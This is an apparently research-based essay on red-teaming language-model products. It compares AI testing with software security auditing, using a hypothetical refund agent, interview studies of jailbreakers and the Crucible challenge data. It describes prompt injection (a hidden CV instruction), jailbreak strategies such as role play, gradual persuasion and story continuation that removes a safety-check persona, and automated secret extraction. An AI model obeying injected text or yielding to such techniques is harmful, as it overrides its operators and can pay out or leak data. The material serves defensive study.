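People make many assumptions while building an AI product. Trainers choose examples that reflect the users they expect. Developers who connect the model to a shop's systems make their own assumptions about customers. Anyone who writes a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious messages, has to guess what those messages will look like.

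*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red-teaming was originally about questioning such beliefs. Israeli analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War because they agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence then set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The paper recommends similar questioning at every stage of an AI system's life, beginning with whether the task needs AI at all. The online shop could calculate refunds from its payment records with a few lines of ordinary code, and use a model only to find out what the customer wants to return.

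The clearest example of a mistaken assumption is in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It describes developers who put their own instructions and text from outsiders into a single prompt, then rely on the model to keep the two apart. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model may obey, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Security people call this prompt injection. An auditor can find this assumption by reading the code that assembles the prompt, much as she would find the one behind the invoice flaw.

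Filters also contain assumptions that a tester can read. A filter that blocks a list of phrases depends on attackers using those phrases, and David C warns against such lists because there are endless ways to reword a message. A tester can work out from the list what its author didn't expect, such as the same request in Portuguese.

The trainers' assumptions are harder to use than a programmer's. A programmer who forgot about discounts wrote a refund function that overpays on every fully returned discounted order. Trainers who forgot about discounts may still have produced a model that handles them correctly, because models often cope with situations missing from their training. A gap in the trainers' thinking therefore makes a failure more likely but not certain, and models also sometimes fail in situations the trainers covered. Outside testers usually can't see the training data either,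 so they have to guess both what the trainers overlooked and whether it matters.

Sinha and colleagues reply that ordinary software can be opaque too, for example when a company sells a program without its source code. Reverse engineers do cope with such programs, but they rely on beacons, which exist because programmers share habits. When one of Votipka's participants guessed where a licence check would be, he was reasoning about where a programmer had decided to put it. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting what happens inside models, but a tester can't yet skim a model's weights the way that participant skimmed the program.

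### A refund agent with a rule

Suppose the shop replaces its returns page with an AI agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and uses a refund tool, a small program that sends money. The invariant is still that, for any order, the total refunded, *R*, never exceeds the total paid, *P*. A customer who paid 50 for three items with a list price of 20 each wants to return them all.

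In the first design, the refund tool's code enforces the rule. When the agent requests a payment, the tool adds the amount to *R* and rejects the request if the total exceeds *P*. If the agent requests 60, no money moves. Weissman's induction applies unchanged. Every operation that pays out money preserves the invariant, so any sequence of them that the model produces does too. The auditor can treat the model as an untrusted user and doesn't need to know how it works.

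She still has an ordinary audit to do. If the tool relies on the agent, instead of the payment record, for the amount the customer paid, the customer might persuade the agent to pass on a false figure. If two refund requests arrive together, both might pass the check before either changes *R*, a flaw much like the one the Michigan students found. The agent may also have a second tool, perhaps for store credit, with no limit. An agent that can run commands on the shop's server may have ways to get at the money that nobody has listed.

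David C recommends this kind of design. He wants developers to put more effort into non-model safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, the shop's agent could do only what the customer could have done herself on the returns page.

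In the second design, the tool refunds whatever amount the agent requests. The only limit is a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions that the shop places before every conversation: "Never refund more than the customer paid." The induction fails because the refund operation can now break the invariant. The agent will probably obey the sentence nearly every time, so the shop has a rule that holds with some probability.

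### What a probability is worth

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt makes the agent overpay. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one overpayment is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of causing an overpayment within 69 attempts, and 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, within 100.

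A tester has to estimate the rate from the results. Suppose she makes 300 attempts and the agent never overpays. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. After *n* attempts without an overpayment, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate per attempt | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts | Clean attempts needed to rule out this rate with 95% confidence |
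|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, 300 clean attempts are still consistent with nearly 100 overpayments a month. If the agent's only error is to refund list prices on orders like this one, each overpayment costs the shop 10 and the total is under 1,000. But the tool in the second design will pay any amount, so one bad conversation could cost 5,000. A cap of 60 on each refund would greatly reduce that loss without changing *p*, so a limit in code is useful even when it is cruder than the real rule.

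The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same message, sending one message 300 times amounts to a single attempt. An average rate of 1% could also mean either that the agent overpays 1% of the time whatever the customer writes, or that it overpays every time on 1% of messages and never on the rest. In the second case, a customer who finds a message that works can reuse it and post it online, and the shop's failure rate may jump within a day. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their hundredth attempt is probably better than their first.

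The 1% limit covers only messages like the ones the tester sent. If she sent 300 ordinary refund requests, she has learned how often honest customers get too much money, but very little about people who are trying to cheat.

Variation also changes how she tests a flaw hypothesis. In the shop without AI, a single refund of 50 refuted the guess that a discounted order pays out too much. With the agent, a refund of 60 still proves that the rule can fail, but a refund of 50 is only weak evidence that it holds. If a certain message makes the agent overpay 10% of the time, a tester who sends it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no overpayment.

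Testing is slower as a result, but still possible. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests for this reason, and security testers have already had to deal with results that vary by chance. Nosco's researchers, for example, ran every fuzzing harness three times. The fuzzer that compared *R* with *P* after each operation would also work on the agent, because the comparison uses only the payment records. The tester would generate conversations instead of button presses and repeat each one many times.

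### Rules that code cannot enforce

The refund tool can't enforce all of the shop's rules. When the shop adds 5 as an apology for late delivery, the tool can cap the payment and check the delivery date. But when a customer writes that a cup arrived with a scratch, there may be no record to check, and the agent has to decide whether to believe her. A rule such as "be honest about a product's faults" is even harder to check, because two testers reading the same conversation may disagree about whether the agent broke it.

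Many of the rules in the behaviour specifications that AI companies publish for their models are of this kind, which supports the objection that an AI tester has no agreed specification to test against. The testing itself is also vaguely defined. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found significant open questions about what AI red-teaming means and how it relates to red-teaming in security. They consider AI red-teaming valuable, but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection.

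The owner of a particular product can answer part of the objection by writing down the rules before the test. *Reality Check* (2025) says a red-teaming exercise needs detailed instructions, rules of engagement and a policy for identifying violations. It also recommends that owners state what they "absolutely cannot allow" the system to do, as well as what they want from it, because this often reveals unstated assumptions. In the shop, the owner might write that the agent must never reveal another customer's address. A rule like this is the closest an owner can come to writing an invariant without a programmer. The owner might then discover that the staff disagree about whether someone sending a gift may see where it went.

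Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to compare AI companies' practices with the companies' own stated safety policies, regulations, and industry best practice. A company's policies give auditors something definite to check, but a company can follow a policy that is too weak. The smart contract auditors faced the same problem with contracts that did exactly what their developers mistakenly intended. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to be able to set their own criteria.

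Testers of ordinary software often lack a specification too. The penetration testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed had to work out by trial and error who was allowed to see what, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a page they received was a leak. But access rules are precise once somebody has stated them, whereas with some AI harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a distressed user, it is hard to know what harm looks like. Sinha and colleagues advise security testers to consult psychologists or sociologists about such harms.

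### Collections of known failures

Past bugs seem the easiest of the three to carry over, since testers can collect messages that made models misbehave and try them on new models. NIST describes a public competition, run by the company Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack 13 of the most capable models. A NIST centre then analysed the data with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. NIST expects data from such competitions to improve future security evaluations, much as published bug reports help human hackers.

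Failures can also carry over from one company's model to another's. Sinha and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to extract a model's training data and reported it to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. Companies train similar kinds of models in similar ways, so a failure found in one is a reasonable first guess for another, even without a copied flaw like the faulty macro that programmers reused in the IBM operating system.

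To organise these records, Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing a distinction from security. The CWE catalogue lists general types of weakness, while a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in particular products. "Text in a customer's message overrides the shop's instructions" is a type of weakness, and a specific message that works on the shop's agent is one case of it, so blocking that message doesn't remove the weakness.

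With a language model, testers have more trouble generalising from one failure to others than they do with ordinary code. The shop's team found the invoice flaw's root cause in the code, then searched for the same mistake elsewhere. If a long, polite message in Portuguese makes the agent overpay, the tester doesn't know whether the length, the politeness or the language was responsible. She can change one feature at a time, but this takes many attempts. If the original works 10% of the time and a shorter version 5%, she needs about 430 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

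Knowing past bugs can also mislead an expert. David C says that many people with experience in web security misunderstand prompt injection because it looks like SQL injection. In both, text that should be data ends up acting as a command. But programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a customer's input as part of the command. No equivalent exists for a language model, because it processes all its text in the same way. An expert who recognises the similarity will correctly see the danger but may expect a similar fix. David C suggests comparing prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

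### Repairs that spread

Correcting the refund calculation affects little beyond the functions that use it. But retraining a model to stop one kind of failure adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so it may weaken a safeguard elsewhere. Some failures have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues mention adversarial examples, images altered so that a model misclassifies them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress.

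They reply that security also has flaws that nobody can fix. Experts consider Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, unpatchable in general. BGP, the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure, but too many people depend on it to replace it. In such cases, engineers block known attacks where they can, make others harder and add layers of defence. The same approach can help the shop. If a filter stops nine in ten messages that would have succeeded, the agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and an attacker needs about 690 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of success. That might discourage someone who wants an extra 10 but not someone who can automate the messages. David C also cites a Microsoft finding that marking outside text as data makes injection harder, and warns buyers to be wary of security products that claim to stop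 it.

The tester has to repeat old tests after every repair. If a message caused an overpayment 10% of the time before the repair, 20 clean attempts afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked, because they would happen 12% of the time even if nothing had changed. She needs 29 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%. *Reality Check* recommends periodic red-teaming to see whether updates have opened new flaws or weakened safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change the model or the software around it and users change their behaviour. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. The shop's 300 clean attempts would then apply only to one version of the model with one system prompt, and the tester would have to start the count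 again for a new version.

The limit in the refund tool still applies when the shop changes models, and it also helps the shop notice attacks. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. In the first design, every refused request for 60 leaves a record that someone can investigate, whereas in the second the tool pays. For decisions that have to stay with the model, such as whether to believe the customer with the scratched cup, David C advises estimating the remaining risk. If the system can't tolerate that risk, he says, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

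## Studies of people who red-team language models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly anyone had experience attacking chatbots. Yet within hours of each new model's release, people posted ways to make it misbehave. Many of these were jailbreaks, messages that get a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. Researchers have studied the people who do this much as they studied hackers, first by interviewing them and later by analysing logs of what they typed.

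### Early testers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The 28 included software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live. This reduces hindsight bias, although people demonstrating to an interviewer probably choose attacks they expect to work.

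The participants did not agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, and others spoke of alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" after analysing the interviews.

"Summon a Demon and Bind It", an interview study of people who attack language models, describes an "alchemist mindset", in which people try things without a theory of why they work. One participant liked the vocabulary of magic because it reminded him that he was playing with something he didn't understand, and kept him from believing his own explanations. He rejected the idea of a toolbox, because people know what a tool does before they use it.

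Inie and colleagues sorted what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five groups:

- changing the language of a request, for example by writing it as code or imitating the developers' own instructions
- persuading the model as one might persuade a person, for example by asking for something small and then for a little more each time
- describing an imaginary world in which the usual rules don't apply
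- using fiction, for example by giving the model a role to play or asking for a poem
- exploiting how models work, for example by asking for the same answer many times because the answers vary

Few of these strategies require knowledge of computing, so the activity is very different from reverse engineering. The list doesn't show which strategies work best or how many people use each one. Inie and colleagues mostly avoided counting because they wanted to map everything people did, even if only one person did it.

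Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot, and many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. Testers shared their successes openly and developers read the same posts, so participants saw attacks stop working from week to week while the interviews were still under way. The broader strategies seem to last longer. Inie and colleagues found that the categories other researchers published later mostly overlapped with theirs.

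The people and tools have changed more than the strategies. Formal red teams for language models barely existed when Inie and colleagues did their interviews, which covered only people who wrote their attacks by hand. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 examples of AI red-teaming, 190 automated and 38 manual. Academics get credit for publishing new automated methods, so these figures probably exaggerate how much everyday red-teaming is automated.

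### Who decides what to look for

Some red-teamers build collections of harmful requests that others use to test models. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such collections. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three worked in industry.

Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search problem, in which the tester looks through a practically endless set of possible messages for as many kinds of successful attack as possible. They usually measured this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Weissman's teams also had more guesses than they could check, but they considered how much damage each flaw would do. A rude joke and a usable plan for a crime count equally toward an attack success rate unless the tester separates them.

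Ten of the 22 had reused other people's collections, and they usually adopted the original authors' definitions of harm. One found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions was mostly rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 copyright requests because he disagreed with their labels. A third chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought these were more serious than fake news about celebrities. His view is reasonable, but anyone who reuses his collection will also test mainly for illegal advice, perhaps without knowing why.

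Nineteen of the 22 participants tested models with single messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Single-message tests can miss such vulnerabilities, just as a tester who returns only one item to an online shop would miss a bug that makes the third refund exceed the payment.

The participants also found it hard to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A model may agree to explain how to build a weapon and then give harmless, fictional instructions. One participant said that checking such answers, for instance on poison gas, requires a professional, but none of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. There are too many answers for people to read, so most testers use another language model as the judge, and a judge may score the same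 message differently on different occasions.

Testers inside companies have less freedom to choose their targets. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed AI systems or did closely related work, most of them for companies. Eleven said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then a serious flaw is expensive to fix, and managers may be reluctant to hear about it.

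One participant's team tested weather prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI system's data. The engineers defending the system could not fix this. Managers had at first been amused by the team's fake weather warnings, but they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. On another project, a tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win.

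Some participants worked from lists of forbidden words. A government project gave one of them four to five thousand sensitive terms, and he wrote messages to see whether the model would repeat them. On a social media platform, a team of four divided up such a list and discussed only the words on it. A list like this is easy to check, and it may satisfy a regulator. But a model can give dangerous advice without using any forbidden word, so this test can't show that the model is safe.

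These accounts come only from the testers. More than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and a junior tester may not know why a manager stopped a test. Still, testers from different companies described similar pressure, which makes a report of few flaws hard to interpret. The software testers in Votipka's study also depended on employers, but outside bounty hunters could look for what the company had missed. Outsiders can attack a public chatbot too, but they can't access an AI system that hasn't been released.

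### People and programs on the same challenges

Interviews can't show which methods work. Dreadnode, a company that sells AI security testing, has much better data on this from Crucible, its free website of hacking exercises. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges from February 2024 to March 2025. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a secret that a model has been instructed not to reveal. Users could type into a chat page or write a program that sent messages automatically.

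Mulla and colleagues found that only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the 6,627 cases, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. A small chance of success on each attempt adds up when people keep trying. The average success rate per attempt is somewhat misleading, though, because the challenges varied widely in difficulty. The rate was 28% on the easiest challenge and 0.03% on the hardest, which attracted about a quarter of all attempts. One user made 37,698 attempts.

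| How the user worked on a challenge | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both by hand and with a program | 187 | 63.1% |

Mulla and colleagues combine the last two rows to get 69.5% for automation. They conclude that automated approaches significantly outperform manual ones but that few people use them.

The gap isn't explained by people who write programs picking different challenges. Using the success rates that Mulla and colleagues give for each challenge, we can estimate that these people would have solved about 48% if they had only matched the manual users on the same challenges. That is almost exactly the overall manual rate.

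A more serious problem is that users chose their own method. Someone who sends six messages, gets bored and leaves counts as a manual failure. Almost everyone who writes a program to attack a challenge is determined to solve it, and people who can write one may also know more about how models work. The comparison is therefore partly between committed and casual users.

The way the researchers labelled the sessions makes this worse. Crucible didn't ask users how they worked, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs. They counted a session as manual if it had ten or fewer messages, and as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages or more than 40 in a minute. A statistical classifier, which relied most on the number of messages, then helped pick out less obvious cases for two language models to judge. So a session could count as automated partly because it was long, and people who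 make more attempts are more likely to succeed whatever method they use.

Some of the totals also don't add up. Mulla and colleagues say they counted a session as automated if either language model flagged it, which gave 868 automated sessions, yet one of the two models alone had flagged 881. They also report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session. At that rate, 868 sessions would have produced about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. The labels are clearly rough, though the difference in success is too large to come from small errors like the first.

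Some users who solved a challenge quickly by hand might otherwise have written a program, and their successes count as manual. This biases the comparison against automation. It also explains why manual solutions look so much faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, since people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

A fairer comparison would assign users to a method at random, or at least compare people who had made similar numbers of attempts. Without one, Crucible is good evidence that persistent users with programs solve more challenges, but weak evidence of how much the programs contribute. It also doesn't directly support the researchers' advice to combine human creativity with automation, since users who worked both by hand and with a program solved fewer challenges than those who used only a program. Many users who did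 both may have turned to a program after failing by hand, so they would have been using it on the problems they found hardest.

In one of the paper's examples, a program sent 614 messages to a chatbot connected to a film database, trying to get the contents of a table the chatbot was supposed to protect. In its last reply, the chatbot refused the request but printed the protected data anyway. A person would probably have given up after a few dozen failures. In another example, someone typing by hand disguised the request as a word game and got the secret after 12 messages.

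The challenges suited automation in one respect, because a program can easily check whether a reply contains the secret. A fuzzer likewise works well when a flaw causes a crash. Judging whether a chatbot's advice might harm a distressed customer is much harder to automate, which may be why the testers in China trusted automated tools so little. Eleven of the 15 in the main part of Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on them, complaining that they were inaccurate or didn't fit the job. But one tester used ChatGPT to write many versions of a good piece of misinformation, and his whole team adopted the idea.

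Public competitions also tend to favour goals that a program can check. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest run by Schulhoff and colleagues, people nearly always had to make a model print one particular sentence, and Inie and colleagues wonder how much this influenced the strategies people used. A participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study who helps to run competitions said that one competition had produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Organisers of events this size need either a goal that a program can recognise or a model to judge the results. Automated attacks can do well in such contests without being good at finding the harms that only a person would notice.

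### How the instructions change the result

Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions given to red-team testers varied in thirteen ways across the 228 examples they reviewed. Some did little more than ask testers to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail and others did not define it at all. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Two exercises that supposedly tested the same system for the same harm could therefore have very little in common.

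To see whether the wording of the instructions matters, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each for three broad areas of harm and at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the area, such as physical harm. The middle versions named a type of harm within that area, such as loss of life, and the most detailed named one specific danger within that type.

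An attacking model used each version of the instructions to write 100 messages, then refined them with a standard method that rewrites failed attacks. The researchers tried the results on five target models, making 22,500 attacks. They kept the attacker, the method and the judge the same so they could attribute differences in success to the instructions.

Instructions with the least or most detail led to more successful attacks than those in the middle, and short or long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues saw the same patterns when they used one of the most advanced models as both attacker and target.

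The results on detail are the most convincing, because the researchers deliberately varied the amount of detail within each set of instructions. Differences in length, examples and definitions came mostly from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. For example, if the exercise that defined harm carefully also had stricter rules of conduct, it would be hard to tell which of the two made the attacks less successful.

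It is also unclear whether people would respond the same way, because the original instructions were written for human testers but the attacker in the experiment was a language model. A careful definition of harm may make a model more reluctant to write the attack but may help a human tester. Examples may also affect people differently. They might help a beginner get started but also lead everyone in the group to try the same thing.

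A higher success rate doesn't always mean a better test either. A hundred successful attacks that exploit one weakness are less useful to the company than ten that reveal different ones. An organiser who wants to learn about unexpected harms might therefore prefer broad instructions, even if they led to fewer successes. Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should publish the instructions along with the results, because readers can't interpret the results without them. The results of the code review experiments also need to be read alongside the instructions, because a reminder about security changed how much developers found.

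### Shared failures that go out of date

Red-teamers learn from past failures as much as hackers do, but they keep poorer records. Inie and colleagues' participants picked up ideas from Twitter, Reddit and private chat groups, adapted them and posted the results. One participant said that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were responsible for most of this work. Even members of a professional red team went back to copying Twitter users when they began testing language models, because their academic methods suited systems that output a number instead of text.

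Most participants had no organised way to record their messages or the model's replies, and many thought they should have one. One described his notes as a jumbled mess. Most of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered around the internet, although a few people collected and annotated them. Hackers' private lists may be just as messy, but hackers also have a public catalogue of weaknesses and detailed bug reports. Security groups have begun to build similar catalogues for AI, such as a list of the ten most important vulnerabilities in applications that use language models. Inie and colleagues point out that these catalogues record the results of attacks but don't explain how people came up with the attacks.

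A screenshot of a successful jailbreak also becomes outdated faster than a good bug report, which explains a mistake that programmers may repeat elsewhere. The screenshot shows only that certain words worked on a certain model, and the developers may have seen it too.

This may be why a manager told one of the testers in China to use his imagination, saying that engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. Ren and colleagues think such advice can stop testers from working through known risks systematically. Experience with ordinary software supports this view, since attackers have often exploited variants of flaws that vendors had already tried to fix. A tester would probably do better to vary an old jailbreak than to ignore it because it is old.

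### Testing without learning the cause

Red-teamers send a message, read the reply, change something and try again, sometimes for an hour or two without noticing the time. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. The reverse engineers whom Votipka watched also moved between guesses and experiments, but what they learned about the program from each experiment stayed true. Once they knew that a function encrypted data, for example, they could use that to help explain the functions around it.

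A red-teamer learns much less from a single reply. The message may have worked because of its wording, because of something earlier in the conversation, or by chance. One participant complained that once a model puts werewolves in a story, it never takes them out. Some participants repeated the same request, and others started a new conversation so that earlier text wouldn't affect the answer.

Some participants also recreated the situation with their own system prompt, which contained a secret and an instruction never to reveal it, and attacked that. If the secret appeared, they knew for certain that the attack had worked. They could also vary the instruction to see how much it affected the model's behavior. Smart contract auditors do something similar when they write an invariant, a rule precise enough to test.

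Ren and colleagues identify four steps in companies' red-teaming: guessing at risks, designing tests, running them and proposing fixes. None of these matches Weissman's step of generalising from a confirmed flaw, perhaps because testers can't trace a bad reply to a line of code.

Some testers organise their tests to reveal patterns in a model's failures. One participant in the study by Inie and colleagues drew up a grid with types of attack along one side and characteristics such as race, gender and age along the other, then tried every combination. This showed where a model failed most often. The tester could report that the model was weaker on gender than on age without knowing why, and the company could use that information when it next trained the model.

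### Guessing at what the makers believed

An auditor asks what the programmer assumed. Red-teamers seem to do this rarely, at least when they attack the model itself. One participant in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* defined red-teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. Testers can do that without knowing what the creators assumed, though they do have to know what the creators wanted, which companies often state publicly.

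Participants who had theories usually had them about the training data. One wrote to models formally and without spelling mistakes because he suspected that badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers, so a model trained on that text might also give worse answers to badly written questions. Much like an auditor, he was reasoning about how the system came to be the way it is, but he was considering the behavior of millions of internet users instead of a programmer.

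Testers have more to reason about when a developer has built something around the model. One participant discussed a safety check that was a prompt asking the model to judge each request as a particular security-minded person would. Attackers got past it by continuing the story so that this person was no longer there. The developer had expected the model to treat the check as a rule, but the model treated it as text to continue. David C warns about this kind of mistake in his discussion of prompt injection, and an experienced auditor could have spotted it from the design alone.

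Knowing how a system was made can also narrow a tester's thinking. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults connected with the training, so they start to think like the defenders and become less creative. This was his opinion, and he didn't compare testers who knew about the training with testers who didn't. Votipka's in-house testers had a similar problem when they adopted the developers' beliefs.

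### Whether a security background helps

The people in these studies came from many occupations, which suggests that a career in security isn't necessary to red-team language models. But Inie and colleagues chose people who were already well known for jailbreaking, so we can't tell how many others in each occupation tried it and failed.

They summarise an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants from different backgrounds. Those without computing training or expertise in language models could still jailbreak models effectively. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. This resembles the results for software, where practice at the particular task predicted success better than years of general experience. However, people who had succeeded before would rate their knowledge higher, so the ratings may reflect talent as much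 as learning.

Crucible could in principle provide a better test, since every user faced the same challenges. More than 41% of users never solved one, so users differed in something that affects success. If the website had asked users about their jobs and previous practice, researchers could have compared penetration testers with other users who made the same number of attempts.

How much security expertise helps probably depends on the challenge. Getting a chatbot to reveal a secret through a word game takes skill with language, and a novelist might be as good at it as a penetration tester. In the film database challenge, it helps to know how people write database queries and where programs tend to reveal information in their error messages. Security experts should have a larger advantage when a model is connected to other software, because they already know how to test more of the system.

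## Tests with more and less knowledge of the system

Most red-teamers see only a model's replies. Security testers face the same limit when a client gives them a running program without its code, and researchers have compared what people and tools find with and without the code.

### Source code and the running program

Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, studied nine versions of the same website, written for a contest by professional teams that each had 30 hours. Finifter spent about 26 hours reviewing the source code of all nine by hand, using the contest's specification and the flaw hypothesis method. The researchers also attacked each running site with Burp Suite, a commercial tool that doesn't need the source code, and checked its reports themselves.

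Together, the two methods found 91 flaws. The review found 71 and the tool found 39, but both found only 19 of the flaws. Eighteen of those 19 were in one program that had no protection against cross-site scripting. In the other eight programs, the two methods found 58 flaws and had one in common.

The review did better on flaws that let someone bypass a login or permission check. It was also the only method that found insecurely stored passwords, which a tool that examines web pages can hardly detect. The tool found more SQL injection and more cross-site scripting where the site immediately repeats text from a request. It did worse on cross-site scripting where the site stores the text and shows it to someone later.

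Finifter missed 20 flaws that the tool found. Eight were in ready-made framework code that he hadn't set out to read. For another eight, he had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he knew what to look for but overlooked it. Only the remaining four suggest that he may have lacked the knowledge to find them. But the experiment compared a person reading code with a program attacking the sites, so it can't show what Finifter would have found by attacking them himself.

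Andrew Austin (2011), in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, compared four methods for finding vulnerabilities on Tolven and OpenEMR, two open-source systems that store patients' records. In unplanned testing, people tried whatever their experience suggested. In planned testing, they ran 137 tests that other researchers had derived from written requirements for such systems. The other two methods used tools, one to attack the running system and one to analyse its source code, which nobody reviewed by hand.

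In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Sixty-two students did the unplanned testing, and the planned tests came from a public security standard. The table shows how many flaws each method found.

| Method | Tolven | OpenEMR | OpenMRS | OpenMRS, more severe flaws only |
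|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned testing by people | 0 | 12 | 185 | 165 |
| Planned testing by people | 37 | 63 | 37 | 32 |
| Automated attack on the running system | 22 | 710 | 23 | 17 |
| Static analysis of the source code | 50 | 1,321 | 823 | 142 |

The largest numbers depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Static analysis reported 984 SQL injection flaws in OpenEMR, and all of them went through one database function that checked its input badly. Elder and colleagues merged repeated reports of the same flaw and reduced 787 genuine alerts from their attack tools to 23 vulnerabilities. At that rate, the 710 flaws in OpenEMR would come to about 21.

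The methods found few of the same flaws. Static analysis found 1,371 flaws in Austin's two systems. Of these, the automated attack found five, unplanned testing five, and planned testing six. In OpenMRS, the other three methods together found only one of the 823 flaws that static analysis found. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* covers Austin's two health record systems and a third, and also reports that each method found largely different flaws.

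The planned tests found most of the design flaws, which are mistakes in how the system was designed rather than slips in the code. In Austin's two systems, 83 of the 100 flaws these tests found were design flaws, and 66 of those concerned poor records of what users had done. A static tool is unlikely to notice a missing record, because no line of code is wrong. The tester has to know that the system should keep one. But the plan partly determined this result, because 58 of the 137 tests were about logging, as Elder and colleagues point out.

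In unplanned testing, the sixty-two students found half of the 329 more severe flaws in OpenMRS by using the system. In the earlier study, one person spent 15 hours on Tolven and found nothing. People without the code can therefore do very well, but a client who hires one tester for a week shouldn't expect the results of a large group.

### What there is to know about a model

Someone who reads a program's source code learns how it works, how its parts fit together and, from the names and comments, much of what its author intended. With an AI product, this knowledge is often spread across different places, so a tester may have one part without the others.

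For the shop's refund agent, the company that trained the model knows how it was trained, including which examples it learned from and which replies earned a high score, and what went wrong in earlier tests. The shop knows the product around the model, including the system prompt, the refund tool and any filter. The intended behaviour is a set of rules about what the agent should and shouldn't do. The shop may have written some of them down, the model's maker may have published others, and some are known only to the shop's staff.

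An auditor can use knowledge of the product much as she would use source code. If she can read the refund tool, she can see in minutes whether it caps payments, which might otherwise take thousands of messages to establish with any confidence. She can also tell which part of the system produced a result. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a tester who sees only the replies can't study a filter separately from the model. If the agent refuses a suspicious message, she doesn't know whether the model would have refused it without the filter, which matters if the shop later replaces the filter.

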